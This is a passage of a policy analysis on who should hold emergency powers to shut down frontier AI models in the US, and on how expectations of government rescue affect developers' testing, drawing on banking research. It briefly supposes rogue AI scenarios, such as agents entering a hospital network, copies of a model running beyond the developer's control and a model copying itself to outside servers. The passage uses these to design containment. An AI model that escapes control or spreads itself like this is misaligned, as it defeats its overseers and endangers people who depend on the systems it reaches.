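The administration has so far relied mainly on developers' promises. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The agreement is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge.

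The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nobody can enforce it in court. It also provides for no common testing method or government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company's auditor could approve safeguards that another's would reject.

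On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same January date, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

An auditor could discover that a shutdown system is weak before anyone needs it. But the Accord gives nobody outside the company the power to use that system, and a board committee that meets a few times a year is poorly placed to respond to an emergency at night.

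### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force on 4 October, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force is responsible for plans to respond to AI-enabled threats, as Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* notes. It held its first official meeting on 15 October and set up three committees, listed in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*:

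- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, leads the one on reporting and response.
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, leads the one on critical infrastructure.
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), leads the one on law enforcement.

The Force also asked the president's science advisers to study cyber risks, biological risks, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). CNA reports that David Sacks, who publicly defended the Fable 5 order, will lead the study.

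The Force cannot order a model offline. Clayton told CNBC that enforcement would go through the FTC or the Justice Department. The members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department set up its own AI task force in November to deal with foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters. That remit does not clearly cover a model that malfunctions on its own.

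The Force is also temporary. Its 120 days run from its first meeting and end around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the Accord's last deadline. Unless Trump extends its term, the Force will have little time to check whether the companies kept their promises.

Kupor told CNBC that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors report to company boards, while officials keep the ability to verify the results and pursue enforcement. His proposal would make the Accord considerably stronger, but nobody has yet made it a rule.

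### Michael's threat and Cato's objection

Speed is the best argument for giving the White House control, and Emil Michael makes it most bluntly. In an October interview, he said export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line if they did not cooperate. He added that Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A president can also make the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and Commerce work together, which no single department can do.

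However, refusing to cooperate is a poor trigger for a shutdown. A developer may refuse a request because officials have misunderstood the evidence, and a developer that cooperates fully may still have a dangerous model. Michael's position makes this worse because his committee is designing the system through which developers will warn the government of hacks and jailbreaks. A developer that finds a fault would have to report it to the official who has threatened uncooperative companies with sanctions. The task force has told developers that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), but it has not published any protection for those that report promptly.

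The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that no specific statute limits what Michael threatens to do. The government can withdraw a model without meeting any threshold, publishing its reasons or offering an appeal. Cato fears that a president could use this power against a company whose chatbot he considered "too woke", and so punish constitutionally protected speech.

Companies can turn to the courts, although Cato claims they cannot. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's supply-chain label, and one of its customers sued over the Fable 5 order. But a judge has little basis for assessing an order if officials never published their criteria. The 2018 export-control act also exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary law on judicial review, so a company usually has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that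 their decision was unreasonable.

Congress can still hold hearings, and Engadget expects the newly elected Democratic majorities to investigate AI companies' dealings with the administration. These inquiries would provide some accountability months later but would not restore a wrongly withdrawn model.

### Homeland Security or Commerce

A department can act almost as quickly as the White House, and under tighter limits if Congress writes the law well. The president's order of 2 June gave the leading roles in the secure release of frontier models to the Treasury, the NSA and DHS's cyber agency, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. But Commerce took Fable 5 offline ten days later.

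Representatives Lieu and Moran, the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, favour DHS. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already works with utilities, hospitals and telecoms companies, so it could judge both what a dangerous model might damage and what would fail if the model became unavailable.

DHS has less experience with frontier models and can be slow to write rules. Khan points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but that four years later the definition of a reportable incident is still not settled. Congress would therefore do better to write workable definitions into the AI Kill Switch Act than to rely on DHS to revise them.

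The Atlantic Council would let Commerce's export-control bureau order restrictions after CAISI makes a written finding. CAISI already tests models with developers' consent, and the bureau has considerable influence abroad because much of the world's AI runs on American chips. In November, Commerce issued a rule requiring data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get US licences for certain transfers of advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. The rule was meant to keep China from using computing power in other countries, and DHS has no comparable tool.

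Commerce's existing powers suit chips better than hosted models, though. Licensing also tends to produce an all-or-nothing result, as it did with Fable 5. Rasser (2026) raises this problem in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Because Commerce exists partly to promote American business, it may also hesitate to withdraw a successful export.

CAISI's size is a separate problem. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have to test every frontier model before release but could not block one, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan observes that the requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep up. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and a team needs eight weeks to test one. The 20 tests would take 160 team-weeks, but three teams working every week of the year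 would provide only 156, and several models might arrive in the same month.

On 10 June, Anthropic proposed a stricter system, modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed required tests. Two days later, Commerce withdrew Fable 5 without any such tests or rules. Anthropic's proposal would have given officials more formal power than they had, but the company would also have known which tests its models had to pass.

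If Congress creates a new stop power, it can give it to either Commerce or DHS. DHS then looks like the better choice to issue orders, provided that CAISI makes the technical finding. Developers could talk to CAISI without talking to the department that might shut them down, and Commerce could still use its chip licences against machines abroad.

### An agency on the financial model

Both departments answer to a president who may favour one developer or be facing an election. As in financial regulation, the power could instead go to a single agency protected from political pressure, like the Federal Reserve, or to a council of agency heads, like the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created in 2010 to watch for risks that no single regulator would notice.

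Mehta's proposals borrow from bank supervision, and Khan gives another reason to follow its methods. An agency that changes binding rules should consult the public, give reasons and have some independence from the companies it regulates. Companies could then make plans based on the rules, and the most powerful companies would find it harder to rewrite them in private.

A council would probably be too slow for emergencies. The Financial Stability Oversight Council took about 17 months to decide that the insurer MetLife needed stricter supervision, and a federal judge overturned the decision in 2016.

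Legal independence may also fail in practice. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in 2025, although the law allows dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The FTC's chairman is now also a vice chair of the president's AI task force, which negotiates with OpenAI. The FTC is also investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to reports cited by Cato.

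A new agency could still do the slower work well, such as setting capability thresholds, inspecting shutdown plans and running drills. A department that can act the same day would issue the emergency order.

### Courts as reviewers

Federal judges are the most independent of the American candidates. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order on the day the government asks for one, sometimes before hearing the other side. But the government needs a legal claim, and a judge who has never examined a frontier model would have to rely on the first experts to testify.

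Judges are better placed to review an order than to make one. Under US surveillance law, the Attorney General can authorise emergency surveillance for foreign intelligence without a judge's approval, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let officials stop a model at once and require them to justify the order within a week to judges with security clearance. The House bill contains no such deadline.

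The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually hears only from the government. A court reviewing an order to cut off an AI model should also hear from the developer, through a lawyer with security clearance who can see and question the classified evidence. Hospitals and businesses that lose access to the model should also be able to ask for an exemption.

### Reaching across borders

The EU's AI Office has clearer legal authority than any American agency, and it doesn't answer to the American president. It could therefore act even if the American government protected a favoured developer. But its power covers only the European market, so it could not by itself stop an American company from running a model in Texas.

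In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much stronger international body in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. The body would develop advanced AI under a worldwide ban on anyone else doing so and a cap on computing power. An emergency shutdown would be fairly simple because only one organisation would have the most advanced systems. But governments would first have to give up their own companies' lead, and no government with a lead has shown any wish to do so.

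The United States has since moved further from that idea. In November 2026, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that on the same trip, Trump and President Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It doesn't cover what either country would do about an escaped civilian model.

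Chatham House, a London policy institute, made a more modest proposal in 2026. Governments would draft emergency protocols in advance and agree on "red lines", such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. Crossing a red line would activate a specific protocol, such as one for reporting the threat. Within their own countries, governments would gain temporary powers to demand data and restrict AI systems when pre-defined triggers were met, and courts could enforce limits on those powers. National AI safety institutes, such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, would be the technical authorities and send experts to help one another.

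Chatham House's main precedent is an American draft agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The draft was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016, so they could agree faster once they had the political will. This supports preparing texts early, but it is weak evidence for how to handle an emergency that lasts hours. Chatham House accepts that large multilateral meetings are too slow for an immediate response and recommends direct channels between officials.

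Each country could name an office that is staffed day and night, agree with other countries on how to verify a foreign request, and specify in advance which data centres that office can order to disconnect a machine. This may be the most useful protocol for the first few hours of an emergency, and allies could set it up without waiting for China or a treaty.

### Why few organisations prepare

Even governments and companies that would benefit from such arrangements have reasons to put them off. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the benefits of preparing for an accident are spread across society, while the costs fall on the few organisations that do the work. Suppose a shutdown drill costs a cloud company $10 million and reduces expected losses from AI accidents by $60 million, $6 million of which the company would have borne. The drill's total benefit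 is six times its cost, but the company loses $4 million by holding it.

Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to jointly contribute enough money to prevent a simulated climate disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and would all have preferred to cooperate. AI companies are similarly unsure where the danger begins and what the others will do. A company may also prefer to keep its plans vague because a published threshold would limit its freedom to bargain with regulators.

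Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself to outside servers but does not improve itself further. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each report what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. These plans would be checked for gaps and contradictions, such as a developer planning to ask its cloud company to disconnect a server while the cloud company plans to wait for a court order.

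Organisations with good plans could receive easier access to public computing or government contracts. Some would post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred. There could be disputes over whether a trigger had occurred, and nobody has tested the scheme. The filings would also be useful to an attacker, so Mengesha would restrict access to them. But even a basic registry would show officials which organisations had no plan.

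### Splitting the roles

Because each institution fails at least one test, Congress could divide the work so that one body detects danger, another orders a shutdown, a third reviews the order and a fourth pays for the consequences.

Aviation shows why the body that receives reports should not be the one that punishes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine pilots, pays for the system but does not run it. Frontier developers are too few to stay anonymous for long, so an AI version would need a legal promise that officials won't use a report as evidence for a fine if the developer made it promptly. Officials should still be able to stop the model involved.

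Suppose a developer's monitor detects at 2 a.m. that its agents have entered a hospital network. The developer pauses them and tells CAISI, which learns that copies are still running at a firm that licensed the model. CAISI sends DHS a written finding, and DHS asks the hospital what depends on the model before ordering the firm and its cloud provider to disconnect the copies. A court reviews the order within seven days.

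Each transfer takes time, and a capable system could exploit the delay. DHS should therefore be able to suspend a model on its own evidence if CAISI has not answered within, say, two hours. The suspension would end after 24 hours unless CAISI had made a finding. This rule weakens the separation of roles during the first day, when speed matters most.

A separate institution should pay the compensation. If DHS had to compensate customers from its own budget, it would have a reason to hesitate before cutting off access, and a department that held shares in the developer would have a stronger reason.

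Supply and financial powers need different holders. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau already runs the Defense Production Act's priority-order system for most industrial goods, so its staff know how to move a government order to the front of the queue. The Federal Reserve is a less likely rescuer than its history suggests, because since 2010 its emergency lending to non-banks has required the Treasury's approval and a programme open to many borrowers. It could not set up a loan for one failing developer, so a rescue designed for one company would probably need Congress.

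| Power | Who holds it in December 2026 | Who should hold it | Who should review its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving warnings and assessing danger | Developers, with a White House committee designing a reporting system | CAISI, without power to punish | An independent agency that also runs drills |
| Stopping a hosted model | The developer, and Commerce on disputed authority | The developer first, then DHS on CAISI's finding | A special court within seven days |
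| Disconnecting machines in the US | Their owners and cloud providers, or a court | DHS, through procedures agreed with operators in advance | The same special court |
| Disconnecting machines abroad | Foreign governments, with US pressure through chip licences | Foreign governments, under protocols agreed in advance | Courts in each country |
| Redirecting compute | The president under the Defense Production Act, largely through Commerce | Commerce, using a list of urgent services drawn up with DHS | Congress, and courts for compensation claims |
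| Financial rescue of one developer | Congress | Congress, with the Treasury managing the money | Congress's auditors |
| Closing a failed developer | Bankruptcy courts | Bankruptcy courts, with a specialist manager who can step in early | Appeals courts |

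## How the expectation of rescue changes what developers do

A developer must decide how thoroughly to test a model before anyone knows whether it will cause harm. An invented example shows how much public help it would take to change that decision.

### One more month of testing

Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $2 billion, mostly in delayed sales, and would cut the chance of a $1,000 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. On average, the extra month would save society:

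0.5 per cent × $1,000 billion = $5 billion

The developer is worth $500 billion and can't lose more than that, so the month of extra testing saves it $2.5 billion. That is more than the $2 billion cost, so it tests. But if it expects a rescue to cover 40 per cent of its loss, an accident would cost it $300 billion and the month would save it $1.5 billion, which is less than the testing costs. It therefore launches the model without the extra testing, although the testing was worth $3 billion more to society than it cost.

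In this example, the developer skips the test if it expects a rescue to cover more than 20 per cent of its loss. A developer worth less than $400 billion would skip the test even if it expected no help. One worth $1,000 billion would skip it only if it expected a rescue to cover more than 60 per cent of its loss. The expectation of rescue therefore matters most to a developer that is already close to skipping the test.

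After the accident, the victims' claims would exceed what the developer could pay by $500 billion. The government could pay the victims that amount without making the developer any less careful, because the developer's owners would lose everything either way.

### When a government would help an AI developer

In a December 2025 article, Trout applies the idea of charity hazard to AI. He says it requires an accident large enough to force an emergency response and an industry that seems important enough for the government to prop up. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which he says did not fund the research.

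He considers the first condition met until experts can rule out disasters such as an AI agent disabling critical infrastructure. Many experts are far from ruling them out. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On average, they gave 18 of these risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no additional precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion of losses. The paper warns that its figures are beliefs, not measured frequencies, and Trout is one of its many co-authors. Even someone who thinks the probabilities are far too high would expect a government to respond to a disaster of that size.

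The second condition is less certain. Trout observes that administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as critical to the economy and national security. In 2026, however, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best model off the market and the Pentagon tried to label the company a supply-chain risk, so officials were evidently willing to hurt one developer. They might still rescue the industry. David Sacks implied this when he said that other companies would replace a failed one, but that the country could not risk going backwards.

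Trout also counts emergency containment, relief for victims, and favourable loans or contracts as forms of help. Free containment is a subsidy because it reduces what the developer owes. Suppose the government spends $200 billion to contain the accident in the example and so limits the damage to $300 billion. The accident now costs society $500 billion in total, so the month of testing is still worthwhile because it would save $2.5 billion on average. But a developer that pays only for the damage would save just $1.5 billion on average by testing, so it would skip the test. If the government also billed it for the containment, testing would save it the full $2.5 billion, and it would go ahead.

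Trout's example is the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill. From what he calls a cursory look, the companies responsible seem to have received little charity in the end, but they relied on the government's emergency services and money during the spill, even if they later repaid it. Unlike those companies, which could afford large bills, a developer that already owed its victims more than it was worth could not pay, so threatening to bill it for emergency help would do little to make it careful.

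### Why an expected backlash pulls the other way

A disaster can also turn a government against an industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American regulators and the public turned on the nuclear industry, which became less profitable and grew more slowly. After Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout argues that anyone who expects a similar reaction to an AI accident should expect less of a bailout, and therefore less charity hazard.

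In the testing example, the rescue lets the developer keep $200 billion. If the developer expects new restrictions to destroy more than half of that, an accident would cost it more than $400 billion, and the month of testing would again be worth its cost.

But much of the backlash after an accident falls on companies that did nothing wrong. Trout notes that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima fed anti-nuclear movements in other countries, including Germany and Switzerland. A developer deciding whether to test has no financial reason to consider its rivals' losses. American nuclear operators set up an effective system for inspecting one another only after Three Mile Island, so fear of a backlash had not been enough before then.

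Trout treats bailout and backlash as alternatives "to an extent", but one can follow the other. After 2008, governments rescued banks first and tightened the rules later. A developer might expect the same, and its owners could sell their shares between the rescue and the new rules.

### A promise that is hard to keep

A government can try to prevent charity hazard by announcing that it will not help, but developers that foresee it changing its mind will ignore the announcement. Before an accident, the government wants developers to believe that no help will come, because the belief makes them test. After an accident, it is too late to influence that testing, and refusing to help may make the disaster worse, so the government helps. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the policy that was best to announce is no longer best to carry out.

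Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, model this problem in bank supervision. The regulator in their model can't credibly commit to letting a bank fail, and its only defence is to be unpredictable about which banks it will save. The banks respond by estimating their chances from the regulator's past decisions. Nobody has yet rescued a frontier developer from a disaster, so developers can estimate their chances only from officials' remarks and the treatment of other industries.

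In Dam and Koetter's model, a regulator always does better by saving a bank that is worth saving, so it would not refuse one rescue to convince later banks that it will refuse them too. This may be too pessimistic, since a government that expects many more companies to ask for rescue has a reason to protect its reputation for refusing. But that reason would be weakest in a catastrophe, when refusal would do the most immediate damage.

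### Safety in failing together

A government may find it easier to refuse one company than a whole industry. Farhi and Tirole (2012) model how this affects banks in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*. In the model, a bank can grow faster by relying on short-term loans, but it will need new money if a crisis comes. The central bank can help by cutting interest rates. That is a blunt measure, and some of the harm it does, such as a loss of credibility, doesn't depend on how many banks are in trouble. A rate cut is therefore worth making only if many banks need help, so each bank does better to take the same risks as the others.

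Suppose a rescue programme for AI developers costs $120 billion to set up, plus $30 billion for each developer it helps, and each developer that fails without help does $80 billion of damage to the economy. Each rescue then gains $50 billion before the set-up cost. If two developers fail, rescuing both gains $100 billion, which is less than the set-up cost, so the government does better to let them fail. If three fail, the gain is $150 billion and the government steps in. A developer that expects to fail only when its rivals do can therefore count on help that a developer with a separate weakness cannot.

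Banks in the model make their risks as similar as possible. Breaking them up would not help, because the problem is how much risk they share, not how large each one is. Likewise, ten medium-sized AI developers that share a cloud provider and have the same kind of long-term computing contracts might be as sure of rescue as three large ones.

This reasoning fits a collapse in demand for AI better than it fits a dangerous model. Loan guarantees and cheap credit are broad measures, but officials can stop a single model without an industry-wide programme. Developers also gain from having different safeguards. If one trick gets past the safeguards of several models and officials withdraw them all, a developer with different safeguards could take their customers. Farhi and Tirole discuss earlier work by Acharya and Yorulmazer in which banks avoid taking the same risks because the survivor can buy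 a failed rival, unless a joint rescue is worth more to them. Nobody has measured whether AI developers have a stronger incentive to take the same risks or different ones.

### Evidence from banks

Economists have tested whether banks that expect help take more risks. Simply comparing rescued banks with others would be misleading, because regulators rescue banks that are already in trouble. Those banks would look risky even if expecting a rescue had not changed their behavior.

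Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, examined whether German banks with a better chance of rescue got into trouble more often. They used records of rescues and failures from 1995 to 2006, covering 3,517 banks. The rescue money came from insurance funds run by the banks' own associations. They estimated each bank's chance of rescue if it got into trouble, partly from regional politics, and found that banks with better chances did get into trouble more often. An increase of two standard deviations in the expected chance of rescue, roughly the difference between a low and a high expectation, raised the probability of official distress from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent.

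That is a relative increase of more than 40 per cent, but the estimate depends on the assumption that regional politics affected rescues and not lending. Local politicians who would save a bank might also press it to make unwise loans, in which case the estimate would overstate the effect of expecting rescue.

The 2011 version of the study also examined how supervisors could reduce the extra risk-taking. Measures aimed directly at a bank's managers, such as dismissal, were effective. Penalties reduced it somewhat, and warnings made no difference.

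*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) examines what happened when German savings banks lost their full government backing after a European lawsuit led to its removal in 2001. Because the change came from a legal dispute and not a banking crisis, the effect of losing the guarantee is easier to isolate. The study followed 452 savings banks and 87,702 of their business customers from 1996 to 2006.

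After the decision, the banks stopped lending to their riskiest customers. The average borrower's Z-Score, a measure of financial health, rose by 7.7 per cent, and the average loan shrank by 17.5 per cent. The remaining borrowers paid 0.88 percentage points more interest, even though they were safer. Other German banks, which had never had the guarantee, showed none of these changes. An earlier draft of *The impact of public guarantees on bank risk taking* gave similar figures for borrowers' health and loan size but put the rise in interest at 0.46 percentage points, so the estimate for interest is the least certain.

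On balance, the guarantee evidently made the savings banks less cautious. It could have made them more cautious, because a guarantee lets a bank borrow cheaply, which makes the bank more valuable and gives its owners more to lose. Investors also demanded a higher return on the savings banks' bonds once they heard that the guarantee would end, which suggests that they had been relying on it.

Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, compared banks that the US government approved for financial-crisis aid after 2008 with similar banks that it turned down. The programme invested $205 billion. Relative to the rejected banks, the approved banks' willingness to grant mortgages that were large for the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points, and their own risk of default rose by 21.4 per cent.

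Some banks were approved but never received the money, and they took on similar extra risk. This suggests that the banks were responding to a signal of future help, not to the cash or its conditions. But the government didn't choose banks at random, and it may have approved those that were heading for more trouble anyway. Duchin and Sosyura tried to correct for this by matching similar banks and using banks' links to politicians to predict approval, which reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it. The published article, *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (2014), reports the same pattern.

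A later study of US bank bailouts from 1980 to 2014, described in Esade's *Risky business*, also found that rescued institutions took more risks. *Effects of the EU Resolution Framework on Moral Hazard and Market Discipline* finds that, after the European Union introduced rules for closing failing banks, the banks that had stood to gain from bailouts cut their risks more than other banks did. Expectations of rescue can therefore fall again if a government has a credible alternative.

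### What carries over to AI developers

The banking studies make it plausible that an AI developer would take more risk if it expected help, even without a formal guarantee. A bank that makes a risky loan earns more interest straight away, and a developer that skips a month of testing similarly gets an extra month of sales. In both cases, the possible loss comes later and falls partly on others.

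The size of the effect in banks can't be applied to AI developers. About 8 per cent of German banks were in official distress in an average year, so bankers could see how regulators behaved and adjust. AI developers have no such record to learn from. The studies also measure a bank's own risk of failure or the quality of its loans, while the main concern with frontier AI is harm to outsiders, which a developer's model could cause even if the developer's finances were healthy.

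Banks also depend more on lenders than frontier developers do. A guarantee encourages risk partly because lenders stop charging riskier borrowers more. Frontier developers get much of their money from shareholders, whom a well-designed rescue would not protect. A guarantee would have a stronger effect on the borrowing that pays for their chips and data centres.

Hett and Schmidt give another reason for caution. They used the relation between bond and share prices to measure how closely investors watched companies' risks during the 2008 crisis. Investors watched less closely after the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns, and had almost stopped by the time the crisis peaked. The decline was strongest for investment banks and large financial institutions, and non-financial companies saw no comparable change. AI developers are non-financial companies, but if investors came to see them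 as indispensable, they might watch their risks less closely too, as they did with large banks.

### A shutdown also costs the developer money

A power to shut down models limits the damage they can do and therefore what their developer might owe, which weakens the developer's incentive to test them. But unlike a loan guarantee or a compensation fund, a shutdown also cuts off the developer's income.

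Return to the developer that expects a rescue to cover 40 per cent of its loss and so saves only $1.5 billion by testing. Suppose officials would shut down its model with a probability of 10 per cent if it skipped the extra month and 5 per cent if it didn't, and that a shutdown would cost it $20 billion in lost sales and customers. Testing would save it a further:

(10 per cent − 5 per cent) × $20 billion = $1 billion

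The total is now $2.5 billion, and the developer tests after all.

A brief shutdown would have less effect. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days and covered only some of Anthropic's models. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic's total revenue over 18 days is about $3.4 billion. If a shutdown cost that much, testing would have to reduce the chance of a shutdown by about 15 percentage points to supply the missing $0.5 billion. Customers who left for good would raise the cost and strengthen the incentive to test.

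The threat of a shutdown encourages developers to test only if testing makes a shutdown less likely. If officials were as likely to stop a well-tested model as a badly tested one, the developer would gain nothing from the extra month of testing, however severe the shutdown. Outside testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release, and Commerce still stopped it. Emil Michael's threat to use export controls against companies that don't cooperate mainly gives them a reason to obey. A developer may also find it easier to avoid a shutdown by hiding faults than by looking for them.

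Stop powers also have a time inconsistency problem. Officials may promise to withdraw any dangerous model and then hesitate because hospitals depend on it. A developer that expects them to hesitate has less to fear, and a shutdown becomes less likely as its model becomes more essential. An emergency supply of replacement models would make the threat of withdrawal more believable, and so could make developers more careful.

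### Does a mandatory switch create a false baseline?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has a different objection to the AI Kill Switch Act. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he warns that a required switch could become "a sort of false baseline of safety". Companies would meet the government's standard and stop there "as opposed to competing on safety". This can happen even if nobody expects a rescue, because the developer takes less care once it has complied with the law. Customers may also trust the developer because it has complied.

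Duchin and Sosyura's banks show that such a baseline can mislead. Their capital ratios, which regulators watched closely, improved by 13.6 per cent relative to those of rejected banks, but their risk of default rose. They had moved into riskier loans and securities within the categories regulators used, so the ratios didn't reflect the added risk. Similarly, a developer could pass every inspection of its switch while releasing models it had barely tested.

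But this only partly supports Thierer. The rejected banks also faced capital rules and did not make the same shift. The extra risk came with the prospect of help, so the study shows that capital rules can fail to detect risk, not that they cause it. Trout cites research closer to Thierer's point, in which insurers coached employers more on avoiding discrimination lawsuits than on creating a healthy workplace, and companies put their effort into whatever reduced their legal exposure.

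The American nuclear industry is evidence against him, because a legal minimum did not stop its companies from aiming higher. Operators have to meet federal safety rules, and since Three Mile Island they have also inspected one another and pressed the weakest plants to improve. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, and reports the view that it works partly because regulators can revoke licences and threaten stricter rules. However, nuclear operators compete less fiercely than AI developers do, and they acted after an accident had frightened all of them.

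Thierer's claim also assumes that developers already compete on their ability to shut models down, which the law would require. There is little sign of this, since Stephen Casper knew of no public evidence that they even rehearse shutdowns. A requirement is therefore unlikely to displace voluntary effort. It could still weaken other precautions, such as testing before release, if customers or officials took a working shutdown switch as proof that a model was safe.

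Thierer's comparison with commercial drones doesn't show that strict rules make companies careless. He complains that American rules prevented drones from delivering blood to remote places, as drones do in parts of Africa. That is an argument that strict rules can slow a useful technology, which may also be true of AI.

His warning is most persuasive if a law requires only that a switch exist. A developer could then install one and never test it. Timed drills with outside observers would make it harder to comply without a working switch, though companies might still prepare for the drill and neglect everything else.

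### Looking for the effect in AI developers themselves

A limited search found no study that measures whether frontier developers take less care because they expect a rescue. Such a study would be difficult because there are only a few developers, none has been rescued, and they don't publish what they expect from the government. OpenAI's requests for public support show that it wanted cheaper finance, but they aren't evidence of how it tests its models.

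Developers may also cut corners for reasons unrelated to rescue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes competition that forces companies to trade safety for speed, and weak incentives to prevent harms that fall on other people. In the testing example, a race that raised the cost of a month's delay from $2 billion to $3 billion would make the developer skip the test even if it expected no help. An overconfident developer would also skip it if it believed that testing would cut the chance of an accident only from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, because it would then expect to save just $0.5 billion. Trout thinks overconfidence is common among the founders of technology start-ups. An outsider who saw only the hurried launch couldn't tell which of these explanations was right.

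Researchers could learn more from a sudden change in the prospects of rescue, as Gropp and his co-authors did. If Congress guaranteed some developers' debts and not others, the interest rates each group paid would show within days whether lenders had noticed. But those rates would reflect lenders' expectations, and lenders may know little about a developer's safety work. To find out whether the guarantee changed that work, researchers would need to know how long each developer tested its models before and after the law, how often it delayed a release because of the results, and what its closest rivals were doing at the time. At present, developers decide how much of this to disclose.

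## Setting the terms of rescue and weighing its costs and benefits

A government that cannot credibly refuse to help a developer can still set the terms of that help before anything goes wrong. Bagehot's rule is a guide to central-bank lending. To apply it to AI, officials would have to decide which developers qualify for help, what they must pledge and what penalty they pay. The answers depend on whether the developer is short of resources or has a dangerous model.

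| Bagehot's condition | Developer short of cash or computing power | Developer whose model is causing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Help only sound firms | A supervisor has already checked its accounts and commitments | Officials contain the harm whoever caused it, but help with the bill only if the developer passed tests beforehand |
| Take good collateral | Chips, or the right to take over a cloud contract | Cash or insurance that the developer arranged before release |
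| Charge a penalty | Interest above the normal market rate | The cost of containment, plus a surcharge for reporting late |

A central bank can refuse to lend to an unsound bank, but officials have to stop a dangerous model even if its developer failed to qualify for help. Qualification can therefore decide only who gets loans, spare computing power or help with the costs. The supervisor has to check developers before an emergency, since nobody can audit a developer while its model is escaping.

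Collateral has to keep its value in the emergency it is meant for. A developer's own shares would collapse after a catastrophe, and the government couldn't sell the weights of a model it had just shut down as dangerous. Chips would hold their value after one developer's accident but not in an industry-wide slump. Cash and outside insurance are safer, though no developer could set aside enough cash to cover the worst accidents.

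A high interest rate on emergency loans discourages banks from borrowing needlessly. But a developer that has lost control of a model should call for help at once, and charging it for the call would discourage that. The penalty should depend on how careful the developer was beforehand and how quickly it reported the problem.

### Fees in advance

In the testing example from the previous section, a month of testing costs $2 billion and halves the 1 per cent chance of an accident costing $1,000 billion. The developer is worth $500 billion and expects a rescue to cover 40 per cent of its loss, or $200 billion. Testing therefore saves it only $1.5 billion on average, less than the test costs, so it skips the test.

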